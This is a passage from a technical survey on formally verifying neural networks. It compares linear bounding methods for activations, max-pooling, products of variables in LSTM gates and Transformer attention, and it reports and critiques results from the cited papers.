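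The smallest sound intercept for this slope is 0.620, so the classical shift is too large. The excess grows for complicated formulas, where a program must estimate the derivative's range with interval arithmetic. *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023) notes that the resulting bounds can be very loose. Its alternative is AutoBound, which Streeter and Dillon introduced in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (2022). AutoBound stores each elementary function's tightest interval for r and combines these intervals through sums, products and compositions. In the sigmoid example, the tightest interval is ±0.0298, which gives exactly the smallest sound intercept.

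The line still has the slope of the tangent at x₀, so a verifier would have to move x₀ to get a better line. On this range, 0.204x + 0.528 is much tighter than any line with slope 0.25. Streeter and Dillon applied AutoBound to optimization and to bounding integrals.

*OVERT* (2021) keeps the piecewise-linear bounds instead of reducing them to single lines. It checks neural networks that control physical systems, whose equations of motion also contain nonlinear functions. After replacing these functions with piecewise-linear relations, OVERT can express the whole system, including a ReLU controller, as a mixed-integer program. Piecewise-linear bounds are more precise than one line on each side, but back-substitution cannot use them directly, and the solver has to choose among the pieces.

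### Bounds written by language models

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses a language model to write the general rule that turns an input range into bounds. The rule is written in ConstraintFlow, a small language for such rules, and a second model repairs syntax errors. A checker based on the solver Z3 either proves the rule sound for every possible range or returns a counterexample. When no candidate is sound, a cost function measures how far each one is from soundness, and the best candidate and its counterexample go into the next prompt.

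Gu and colleagues chose HardSigmoid as their worked example because they knew of no published DeepPoly rule for it that was sound for all ranges. The function is 0 up to x = −3, 1 from x = 3 and a straight line in between. For a function this simple, b(m) now gives the bounds without a language model, since f(x) − mx only has to be evaluated at the ends of the range and at the two kinks. The language-model approach has the advantage of producing an explicit rule with a proof that covers every range, and the same procedure can handle operations with several inputs. However, it depends on what the checker can prove, and Z3 does not support all nonlinear operations.

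*Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (2025) applies tunable bounds to the analysis of ordinary programs. Hand-written rules in that field return one fixed result, although infinitely many would be sound, and the paper uses gradients to choose among them. *TorchLean* (2026) formalizes neural networks and their bounds in the proof assistant Lean. Its reimplementation of α,β-CROWN's tuning and splitting is still in progress.

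### What the user has to supply

For a new activation function, the methods ask for different things:

| Method | Required from the user | External solver for soundness | Tunable slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinSyn | formula | dReal | no |
| Templates | formula, derivative, limits on the input ranges | IbexOpt | no |
| SOL | Lipschitz constant; for speed, also the derivative and its Lipschitz constant | none | no |
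| SLiR, exact | formula for the points with a given slope | none | yes |
| SLiR, envelopes | Lipschitz constant, for the whole range or for each part | none | yes |
| AutoBound | formula built from functions it knows | none | no |

LinSyn can use the function's derivative to speed up its local search, or estimate the derivative numerically. If dReal does not support an operation in the formula, the user has to supply a rule for evaluating that operation on intervals. SLiR saves the most programming. With it, Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code for a set of functions that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN.

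SOL and SLiR's envelopes can be unsound if the Lipschitz constant is too small. For example, a user might reuse ReLU's constant of 1 for GELU, whose slope reaches 1.129 at x = √2. A constant that is too large keeps the envelopes sound but makes the search slower or the bound looser.

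## Bounding max-pooling

Max-pooling shrinks the grid of values inside an image classifier by moving a small window, usually 2×2, across it and keeping the largest value in the window at each position. A verifier therefore has to bound max(x₁, …, xₙ), where each input xᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ].

The intercept formula from the previous section carries over. Because the maximum is a convex function, subtracting the sloped part of the bound from it gives a function whose largest value occurs at a corner of the box, so 16 evaluations are enough for a 2×2 window. Choosing the slopes is harder because there is one for each input, and the largest input may differ across the box.

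In the easy case from the first section, one input's lower end is at least as large as every other input's upper end, so the output equals that input. Otherwise, the verifier can still ignore any input whose upper end is below l_max, the largest lower end, because that input is never the largest.

### Lower bounds

Every input is a lower bound on the maximum, and so is every weighted average of the inputs. DeepPoly uses the input whose range has the largest lower end. Two later methods, Ti-Lin and MaxLin, use the input whose range has the largest midpoint. For the ranges [0, 10] and [1, 2], DeepPoly uses the second input, which is never more than 2, while Ti-Lin and MaxLin use the first, whose midpoint is 5.

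### A family of upper planes

Most of the published upper bounds belong to one family. For any number λ ≥ l_max,

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ λ + Σᵢ max(0, uᵢ − λ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ).

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) proves this bound for λ between l_max and the smallest uᵢ that is at least l_max. A small addition to the proof covers larger λ. Suppose x_M is the largest input. No term of the sum is negative, so dropping every term except the one for x_M cannot raise the right-hand side. If u_M ≤ λ, the bound holds because x_M ≤ λ. Otherwise, the remaining expression is a straight line in x_M that equals λ at x_M = l_M and u_M at x_M = u_M. Since λ ≥ l_M, the line is at least x_M at both endpoints, and so everywhere between them. If an input has lᵢ = uᵢ, its term is 0/0 and the implementation must skip it.

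The methods differ in their choice of λ:

- DeepPoly uses the constant u_max, the largest upper end, which corresponds to λ = u_max.
- CNN-Cert, which Boopathy and colleagues published in 2019, looks for the λ at which the slopes add up to 1. It limits λ to the interval in Ostrovsky and colleagues' proof.
- Ti-Lin, from Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, uses the third-largest upper end or l_max, whichever is larger.
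- MaxLin, from Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, uses the second-largest upper end.

MaxLin has a simple two-case formula. Let uᵢ and uⱼ be the largest and second-largest upper ends. If lᵢ ≥ uⱼ, the upper bound is xᵢ, as in the easy case. Otherwise it is

uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ).

This plane depends on only one input and never exceeds uᵢ, so it does not overestimate the output range. Ostrovsky and colleagues included a slightly different form of it in the constraints they published two years earlier.

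For example, let x range over [0, 4] and y over [1, 3]. The table gives the height of each plane at the four corners and at the center, (2, 2):

| Bound | λ | Upper plane | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (4, 1) | (4, 3) | Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MaxLin | 3 | 0.25x + 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| CNN-Cert | 2 | 0.5x + 0.5y + 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
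| Ti-Lin | 1 | 0.75x + y | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| (exact maximum) | | | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

An older bound from Ehlers's verifier Planet (2017) gives every input a slope of 1. Here that bound is x + y, which is above Ti-Lin's plane wherever x is positive. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that Planet's relaxation of max-pooling is not the tightest convex one.

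### Why the height at the center measures volume

For the sigmoid, the upper line with the least area between it and the curve is the one that is lowest at the midpoint of the range. Similarly, for a function of several inputs, the upper plane with the least volume between it and the function is the one that is lowest at the center of the box. This is because a plane's heights at any point of the box and at its mirror image through the center average to its height at the center, so the volume under the plane is that height times the volume of the box. For the same reason, the best lower plane is the one that is highest at the center. An input with the largest midpoint is therefore an optimal lower bound for max-pooling, since it equals the maximum at the center and no lower bound can be higher there.

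The same argument limits how low an upper plane can be. At the corner where xⱼ is at its lower end and all other inputs, including xᵢ, are at their upper ends, the maximum is uᵢ. At the opposite corner it is uⱼ, unless the easy case applies. A sound plane must be at least this high at each corner, so its height at the center is at least (uᵢ + uⱼ)/2. Xiao and colleagues use this pair of corners to prove that Ti-Lin's plane has the least possible volume. MaxLin's plane has the same height at the center, so it is equally good by this measure.

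In the example, MaxLin, CNN-Cert and Ti-Lin all reach the minimum of 3.5, but none of their planes is lower than the others everywhere. As with the sigmoid, the best choice depends on how the rest of the network uses the result. The verifier might need an upper bound on max(x, y) alone, or on max(x, y) − x − y. The second expression can arise when x and y also reach the output by another route, such as a connection that skips the pooling layer.

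| Bound | Upper bound on max(x, y) | Upper bound on max(x, y) − x − y |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 4 | 3 |
| MaxLin | 4 | 2 |
| CNN-Cert | 5 | 1 |
| Ti-Lin | 6 | 0 |
| (exact value) | 4 | 0 |

MaxLin is exact for the first expression and Ti-Lin for the second. A verifier could tune λ by gradient descent instead of fixing it in advance, since every value from l_max upwards gives a sound plane. In this two-input example, the values of λ from 1 to 3 all give the same volume and cover every mixture of the Ti-Lin and MaxLin planes.

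### Writing the maximum with ReLUs

A verifier that already handles ReLU does not need a separate rule for max-pooling, because

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

In the example, x − y ranges over [−3, 3], so the chord above the ReLU is 0.5(x − y) + 1.5. Adding y gives 0.5x + 0.5y + 1.5, which is CNN-Cert's plane. Outside the easy case, the two methods give the same upper bound for any two inputs whose ranges are treated as independent. For the lower bound, adding y to the ReLU line α(x − y) gives αx + (1 − α)y, so tuning α changes the weights in an average of x and y.

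The ReLU form can give tighter bounds when x and y depend on the same earlier values, because back-substitution can then bound x − y more tightly than the separate ranges of x and y do. Neighboring neurons in a convolution often share earlier values because they read overlapping patches of the image. If back-substitution shows that x − y stays within [−1, 1], the constant in the upper plane drops from 1.5 to 0.5. If y is always x + 0.1, back-substitution can show that x − y is never positive, and the verifier replaces the maximum with y exactly. The ReLU form also has a natural split point for branch and bound at x = y.

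For a 2×2 window, the verifier nests the formula:

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = max(max(x₁, x₂), max(x₃, x₄)).

This takes three ReLUs in two successive layers. *RecurJac* (2018) gives O(log n) extra layers for a window of n inputs. In a strictly layered network, y must also pass through the ReLU layer unchanged. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) does this by writing y as ReLU(y − l) + l, where l is the lower end of y's range. *CAPM* (2024) also splits max-pooling into ReLUs, but computes its bounds from the dual of the relaxed optimization problem.

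Nesting can lose a lot of precision. Suppose four independent inputs all range over [0, 1]. MaxLin, Ti-Lin and DeepPoly all give the constant upper bound 1. CNN-Cert gives 0.25(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 0.75, which has height 1.25 at the center. The nested ReLUs give

0.25(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 1,

even when the verifier knows that both inner maxima stay within [0, 1]. This plane has height 1.5 at the center and is nowhere below the constant 1.

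### Certified radii with Ti-Lin and MaxLin

Xiao and colleagues tested Ti-Lin on 13 ReLU networks with max-pooling, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They averaged the certified radius over ten images per network. When every pixel could change independently, Ti-Lin's radii were 37% to 114% larger than CNN-Cert's and 8% to 26% larger than DeepPoly's, with about the same running times. The largest gain was 235.54% over CNN-Cert, on CIFAR-10 with a limit on the total change across all pixels. There is a misprint in the abstract, which gives this figure as 253.54%.

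DeepPoly's constant bound beat CNN-Cert on all 13 networks. This may be partly because CNN-Cert's plane is higher at the center than necessary when more than two upper ends exceed λ, as in the four-input example.

Two years later, Xiao and colleagues compared MaxLin with CNN-Cert and Ti-Lin on 15 networks, including some with sigmoid, tanh or arctan activations. With independent pixel changes, MaxLin's radii were 36% to 111% larger than CNN-Cert's and 4% to 49% larger than Ti-Lin's. MaxLin took about 1.4 minutes per image on the smallest MNIST network in the table below and about three hours on Tiny ImageNet, and the other two methods took similar times.

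The comparison with Ti-Lin is less clear than these percentages suggest. Ten networks appear in both papers with identical CNN-Cert radii, so the networks and images are probably the same. The radii for Ti-Lin nevertheless differ. The table gives them in units of 0.00001:

| Network | CNN-Cert, both papers | DeepPoly, 2022 paper | Ti-Lin, 2022 paper | Ti-Lin, 2024 paper | MaxLin, 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
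| MNIST, 4 layers | 1318 | 2277 | 2569 | 1837 | 2083 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 1288 | 2057 | 2382 | 1817 | 2712 |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 1025 | 1630 | 1848 | 1382 | 1942 |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 647 | 1241 | 1383 | 930 | 1289 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 847 | 1312 | 1655 | 1221 | 1666 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 108 | 162 | 190 | 129 | 147 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 115 | 175 | 211 | 146 | 169 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 99 | 144 | 170 | 120 | 139 |
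| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 66 | 82 | 100 | 83 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 56 | 90 | 106 | 70 | 85 |

Ti-Lin's original radii are larger than MaxLin's on seven of the ten networks. Different bounds for the ReLU layers could explain the discrepancy, but the cause is uncertain. The 2024 comparison uses the same activation bounds for every method, so it is the better test of the pooling planes alone.

Xiao and colleagues attribute MaxLin's advantage to *block-wise tightness*, meaning the least volume between the combined bounds on an activation layer and the pooling layer after it. They state that MaxLin's upper plane is block-wise tightest after a ReLU, although their printed proof omits the plane's constant term. The center argument supports this claim, but it supports the same claim for Ti-Lin. At the midpoint of its input range, the ReLU chord has height u/2, which is the midpoint of the ReLU's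 output range [0, u]. The volume for the two layers together therefore depends on the pooling plane's height at the center of its own box, and this height is the same for MaxLin and Ti-Lin.

MaxLin's smaller slopes are a more likely explanation. In the two-input example, its only slope is 0.25, while Ti-Lin's slopes add up to 1.75. If the upper bounds on x and y are both too high by 0.1, MaxLin's bound rises by 0.025 and Ti-Lin's by 0.175.

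A second set of tests used ERAN, the framework that contains DeepPoly. MaxLin's radii were 14% to 62% larger than DeepPoly's on 11 networks. The third method, 3DCertify, enumerates candidate planes with a geometric algorithm and picks one. MaxLin's radii were 40% larger than 3DCertify's on one network, 1% to 6% larger on nine and 1.4% smaller on the other. 3DCertify took 1.2 to 5.1 times as long as MaxLin.

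MaxLin also did well on PointNets, which classify three-dimensional objects from a set of points. These networks take a maximum over all the points, so they pool far more than four values. The table shows the percentage of objects certified when each point could move by up to 0.005:

| Points per object | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
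| 32 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 64.6 |
| 64 | 32.6 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 47.7 |
| 128 | 4.5 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| 256 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

On one CIFAR-10 network, MaxLin certified up to 9.1% more images than the version of α,β-CROWN available at the time and ran up to 96.5 times faster. So, at least on that network, a better pooling plane can matter more than branch and bound.

### The exact convex hull

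A verifier that uses a linear-programming solver can keep several planes at once. If the inputs vary independently, at most n upper planes describe the upper boundary of the convex hull exactly. They are the planes of the family where λ is l_max or any upper end above l_max except the largest. For two inputs, these are the Ti-Lin and MaxLin planes. The n inequalities max ≥ xᵢ describe the lower boundary.

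Ostrovsky and colleagues' tool CNN-Abs uses up to three of the upper planes. On a small example network, this gave an upper bound of 6.5 on the output, while combining the bounds from Planet, DeepPoly and CNN-Cert gave 7.

A tighter hull is possible when the pooled values depend on the same pixels. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) derives the exact hull for the maximum of d affine functions (weighted sums plus constants) over a shared box of inputs. The formulation adds d binary variables to indicate which function is largest, and has one inequality for every way of assigning one of the d functions to each input. A 2×2 pool placed directly after a 3×3 convolution with one input channel reads 16 pixels, so there are 4¹⁶ assignments, or about 4.3 billion. If a ReLU comes before the pool, the constant zero becomes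 a fifth function.

The solver can start with a few of these inequalities instead of listing them all. It finds a candidate solution, then searches for the inequality that the candidate violates most. This search is fast because the best function can be chosen separately for each pixel. Anderson and colleagues report that a few rounds of this procedure shortened solving times by orders of magnitude on MNIST verification problems.

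The simpler encoding in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* needs far fewer inequalities but is looser until the solver fixes the binary variables. In the two-input example, it allows the maximum to be as high as (3x + 4y + 12)/7, or 3.71 at the center.

Other methods recover part of this extra precision. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) derives the exact hull for a ReLU applied to a weighted sum of inputs in a box, which covers ReLU(x − y) when x and y are weighted sums of the same pixels. It also gives a fast propagation algorithm based on this hull. *PRIMA* (2021) approximates the joint hull of several neurons at a time and supports max-pooling.

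### Choosing a network without max-pooling

A designer who wants to verify a network can avoid bounding max-pooling by choosing a different layer before training. Average pooling takes the mean of each window instead of the largest value. The mean is a weighted sum, so back-substitution passes through it without loss. A strided convolution, which moves its window more than one position at a time, also shrinks the grid and is a weighted sum. Any activation after it still needs bounds. Either replacement changes the function the network computes, so the designer has to train the new network and check its accuracy, and a proof for the new network does not apply to the original one.

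## Bounding the product of two variables

Back-substitution is exact for average pooling because the layer multiplies uncertain values only by fixed weights. Many networks also multiply one uncertain value by another. The verifier then needs linear bounds on xy that hold for all x in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y].

LSTMs do this at every time step. An LSTM reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a memory, the cell state c. Each unit computes four weighted sums f, i, g and o of the current input and the previous outputs, and then

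c_new = σ(f)·c_old + σ(i)·tanh(g),

h = σ(o)·tanh(c_new).

The sigmoids are gates with values between 0 and 1. They set how much of the old memory the unit keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it outputs.

Transformers multiply uncertain values in their attention layers. Each position in the text has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, each a weighted sum of the layer's input. The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query and the other's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer multiplies the value vectors by these weights.

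Gated activations are also products. GELU and SiLU multiply x by a function of x, and some language models apply SiLU to one weighted sum of the input and multiply the result by another weighted sum of the same input. Division needs no separate rule, because x/y is x times the reciprocal of y.

### The four McCormick planes

Within the rectangle, x − l_x and y − l_y are never negative, so their product isn't either. Expanding (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 and moving everything except xy to the other side gives a lower bound. Three similar inequalities give the other planes:

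| Plane | Starting inequality | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y |
| L₂ | (u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y |
| U₁ | (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y |
| U₂ | (u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y |

These are the *McCormick planes*, named after Garth McCormick, who published them in 1976 for global optimization. Each plane is exact along two edges of the rectangle, and so at three corners. At the fourth corner it differs from xy by w_x w_y, the product of the two widths w_x = u_x − l_x and w_y = u_y − l_y.

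The four McCormick planes bound the exact convex hull of the graph of xy. The product is linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed, so every point on the graph is a weighted average of the four corner points. The hull is therefore the tetrahedron with those points as its vertices. Each of its four faces passes through three vertices and lies in one of the McCormick planes.

### Choosing one plane on each side

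A linear-programming solver can keep all four planes. Back-substitution replaces the product with a single linear function, so it can use only one lower and one upper plane at a time.

L₁ and L₂ leave the same volume between the plane and the product. L₁ is below the product by (x − l_x)(y − l_y), which averages w_x w_y/4 over the rectangle, and L₂ is below it by (u_x − x)(u_y − y), which has the same average. At the center, both gaps equal w_x w_y/4. No lower plane can have a smaller average gap or a smaller gap at the center, by the same argument as for max-pooling, applied to the opposite corners (l_x, u_y) and (u_x, l_y). The two upper planes tie in the same way.

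Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, prove that the planes tie and always use L₁ and U₁. This fixed choice takes constant time but is arbitrary, since swapping the names of x and y makes the rule return U₂ instead of U₁. The gap between L₁ and U₁ is (x − l_x)w_y, so the bounds are exact when x is at its lower end and furthest apart at its upper end.

A weighted average of two sound lower planes is also sound. For any α from 0 to 1,

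xy ≥ (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂,

and all these mixtures have the same volume. Every other sound lower plane is on or below one of them throughout the rectangle, so a single number α covers all the useful choices. In GenBaB, Shi and colleagues tune this number by gradient descent and treat the upper planes in the same way.

As an example, let x range over [1, 3] and y over [−1, 2]. The widths are 2 and 3, so every plane in the table should miss the product by 1.5 at the center, (2, 0.5):

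| Bound | Formula | (1, −1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | (3, 2) | Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | −x + y + 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| L₂ | 2x + 3y − 6 | −7 | 2 | −3 | 6 | −0.5 |
| Even mixture of L₁ and L₂ | 0.5x + 2y − 2.5 | −4 | 2 | −3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| (exact product) | xy | −1 | 2 | −3 | 6 | 1 |
| U₁ | 2x + y − 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.5 |
| U₂ | −x + 3y + 3 | −1 | 8 | −3 | 6 | 2.5 |

The best α depends on how x and y reach the output by other routes. The next table gives lower bounds on three expressions that contain the same product:

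| Lower plane | xy | xy − 2x − 3y | xy − 0.5x − 2y |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | −3 | −12 | −5.5 |
| L₂ | −7 | −6 | −5.5 |
| Even mixture | −4 | −9 | −2.5 |
| (exact minimum) | −3 | −6 | −2.5 |

Each lower plane is exact for one expression. For the last expression, the mixture is exact, while L₁ and L₂ are both too low by 3. At the center of the rectangle, however, every α gives the same height, so only narrower input ranges reduce the error there. Halving either range halves this error, which is why verifiers also split the inputs of products.

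### Dot products

For a dot product q₁k₁ + … + q_d k_d, the verifier bounds each of the d products and adds the planes, so the errors add up too. Suppose the vectors have 64 entries, each with a range of width 0.2. The lower plane for each product is then 0.01 too low at the center of the ranges, and the lower bound on the sum is 0.64 too low there. Attention divides the score by √64 = 8, which reduces the error to 0.08. In general, the error after this division is √d·w²/4 for ranges of width w, so doubling the width here raises it to 0.32. Softmax then exponentiates the scores, and an error of 0.32 in a score changes its exponential by a factor of about 1.38.

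Keeping both lower planes for every product would reduce the average gap per product from w²/4 to w²/12. But each lower plane for a sum combines one of the two planes from each product, so a sum of 64 products would have 2⁶⁴ lower planes.

Shi and colleagues used their fixed planes in the first verifier for Transformers and tested it on networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. These networks represent each word as a vector, and the certified radius is a distance that one word's vector can move without changing the classification. The team compared this radius with the distance to the nearest word whose substitution changes the classification. A sound radius cannot exceed that distance.

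On a one-layer network for Yelp reviews, the average certified radius was 0.483 in Euclidean distance, or 48% of that limit. With three layers it was 0.072, or 7%. On networks for movie reviews, the share fell from 69% to 29%. Interval arithmetic certified an average radius of only 0.0003 on the one-layer Yelp network. These radii depend on the bounds for every operation in the network, including softmax, so the products account for only part of the shortfall.

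Back-substitution through attention takes a lot of computation because every output position depends on every input position. Shi and colleagues therefore carry linear bounds on the queries, keys and values forward through each attention layer and use back-substitution for the other layers. On a smaller Yelp network, this combination gave an average certified radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds, compared with 0.947 in 140 seconds for full back-substitution and 0.599 in 12 seconds for forward propagation alone.

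### When the factors are related

The McCormick planes allow x and y to take any pair of values in the rectangle. If x and y depend on the same input, many of those pairs never occur, and the bound can be much too loose.

The simplest case is x·x on [−1, 1]. Setting y = x turns L₁ into −2x − 1 and L₂ into 2x − 1. At x = 0, both planes and all their mixtures give a lower bound of −1, although x² is never negative. Both upper planes become the constant 1, which is the chord of x² and the best possible linear upper bound.

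On any range [l, u], L₁ likewise becomes the tangent to x² at l, L₂ becomes the tangent at u, and both upper planes become the chord. The even mixture of L₁ and L₂ is parallel to the tangent at the midpoint but lies (u − l)²/4 below it. A verifier that detects the square can bound it as a function of one variable and use the midpoint tangent.

SiLU loses precision for the same reason when a verifier bounds it as x times σ(x). Queries and keys are also related, since both are computed from the same layer input. Back-substitution recovers some of this relationship by adding the coefficients of each shared input, as it did when −x − y − 1 became −2x − 1. But it cannot tighten the constant, which the verifier fixed while treating the factors as independent.

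### Joint bounds for LSTM gates

A verifier can bound σ(x)tanh(y) in two stages, first with lines for the sigmoid and the tanh and then with McCormick planes for their product. It can also look for a single plane in x and y that bounds the whole surface. The surface is neither convex nor concave, and there is no closed formula for the bounding plane that leaves the least volume between itself and the surface.

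POPQORN (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) finds such planes by gradient search. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Ryou, Chen and colleagues criticize this search as slow and not guaranteed to converge to the best plane. Their verifier, Prover, instead samples 100 random points in the rectangle and uses a linear program to find the plane with the smallest total gap that is on the correct side of the function at all of them. It then shifts the plane by the largest violation anywhere in the rectangle to make the bound sound.

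Prover computes the shift from a short list of candidate points instead of searching for it. For σ(x)y, the largest violation is always on the boundary of the rectangle. Along an edge with fixed y, the candidates solve σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = A/y, where A is the plane's slope in x. For σ(x)tanh(y), candidates may also lie inside the rectangle, where they satisfy a fourth-degree equation in σ(x).

Suppose that x lies in [0.4, 1.6] and y in [−0.79, 0.62], and that the lower plane has slopes 0.04 and 0.46. The smallest value of σ(x)tanh(y) − 0.04x − 0.46y is −0.2484, at the corner (1.6, −0.79), so the sound bound is

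σ(x)tanh(y) ≥ 0.04x + 0.46y − 0.249.

Ryou and colleagues print this example with the constant 0.01. At that corner, their plane equals −0.289 and the function equals −0.548, so the plane is not a lower bound over the ranges they give.

Prover can also tune its planes. It cuts the rectangle along each diagonal in turn and repeats the linear program with samples from each of the four triangles. With the plane for the whole rectangle, this gives five sound planes below the surface and five above it, and gradient descent finds the mixture that gives the tightest bound on the output. For a plain product xy, the triangles on either side of one diagonal would give L₁ and L₂, so Prover's mixtures extend the same idea to curved surfaces.

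Tuning matters more in deeper networks. Ryou and colleagues tested LSTMs that read an MNIST image in four slices, with 32 units per layer and pixel changes of up to 0.01:

| LSTM layers | Certified with fixed planes | Certified with tuned planes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 91% |
| 2 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 65% | 95% |

The comparison between Prover and POPQORN used ten images, each cut into seven slices. Prover certified larger radii than POPQORN for every slice, with both fixed and tuned planes. When only the first slice could change, Prover took an average of 65 seconds per image with fixed planes and 348 with tuned ones, while POPQORN took 2,160.

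Prover also verified classifiers of spoken words. On a set of spoken digits, tuning roughly doubled the number of recordings certified against perturbations of up to about 1/3,000 of the signal's peak. These classifiers square the signal and take logarithms before passing the result to the LSTM, and Prover bounds both operations as functions of one variable. With perturbations a tenth as large, replacing these linear bounds with plain intervals reduced the share of recordings certified with fixed planes from 86% to 61%.

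Paulsen and Wang also applied LinSyn to whole gates, as functions of two variables. They compared it with auto_LiRPA's two-stage bounds and with POPQORN on LSTMs that classify movie reviews. Only the first word's vector could change:

| LSTM | auto_LiRPA | POPQORN | LinSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid and tanh | 93% in 37 s | 93% in 1,517 s | 90–91% in 1,074 s |
| With LogLog | 16% in 1,072 s | – | 82% in 2,859 s |
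| With hard tanh | not supported | – | 64% in 2,300 s |

On the standard LSTM, joint bounds proved nothing extra and took about 30 to 40 times as long. Paulsen and Wang explain that the gate's two inputs are separate variables, so bounding the factors one at a time loses little. The large gain with LogLog probably comes from the activation function itself, which auto_LiRPA must break into a chain of exponentials. For ordinary LSTM gates, two-stage bounds are therefore sensible to try first.

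### Tuned planes for attention

Two papers from 2026 tune the product planes in Transformers. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, compare two families of planes. One contains the mixtures of L₁ and L₂, and of U₁ and U₂. For the other, they first derive a curved lower bound that is convex, so that any plane tangent to it is also a lower bound on the product. On the square where x and y both range over [−1, 1], the curved bound is

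xy ≥ (x + y)²/2 − 1.

Averaged over the square, this bound is 2/3 below the product, compared with 1 for a McCormick plane. The advantage disappears when the verifier replaces the curved bound with a tangent plane. If x + y equals s at the touching point, the tangent plane is

s(x + y) − 1 − s²/2.

The mixtures of L₁ and L₂ on this square are m(x + y) − 1, with m between −1 and 1. Each mixture is higher by s²/2 than the tangent plane with the same slope. Each tangent plane steeper than L₁ and L₂ lies on or below one of them throughout the square. Therefore, no tangent plane is tighter than the mixtures.

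The experiments agree with this. Huang and colleagues tested both families on review classifiers like those in the 2020 Transformer study, using 60 combinations of sentence and word position for Yelp and 50 for movie reviews. The average certified radii in Euclidean distance were:

| Network | Fixed planes | Tangent planes | Mixtures | Gain from mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% |
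| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% |
| Movie reviews, 1 layer | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| Movie reviews, 2 layers | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
| Movie reviews, 3 layers | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |

With other distance measures, the mixtures' gains ranged from 0.3% to 10%. On three-layer networks, checking one radius took up to 100 seconds with the mixtures and up to 21 seconds with the fixed planes. The paper's introduction says that the approach verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. The results section says instead that the new methods certified a larger radius than the fixed planes in more than 85% of cases, and the paper's counts support this.

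Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reach the same mixtures in another way. Their tool, BuFFeT, starts from the tighter of the two upper planes at each point and writes it with a ReLU:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

The ReLU has a minus sign, so an upper bound on the whole expression needs only a lower bound on the ReLU. Replacing ReLU(z) with αz gives

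(1 − α)U₁ + αU₂.

Setting α = 0 gives the fixed plane from 2020, and α = 1 gives the other upper plane. The lower planes work the same way. Replacing the ReLU with a line loses the extra precision of using both planes, so the improvement has to come from choosing α well.

BuFFeT has two ways to choose α. The simpler version, r-BuFFeT, uses DeepPoly's rule for ReLU, which sets α to 1 if the ReLU's input range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 if it extends further below. But over the full rectangle, U₁ − U₂ always ranges from −w_x w_y to w_x w_y, so the rule as printed always ends in a tie. In the earlier example, U₁ − U₂ is 3x − 2y − 5, which ranges from −6 to 6. The implementation presumably computes the range differently or has a tie-breaking rule. Back-substituting U₁ − U₂ as a single expression could give an asymmetric range, because the two factors are related.

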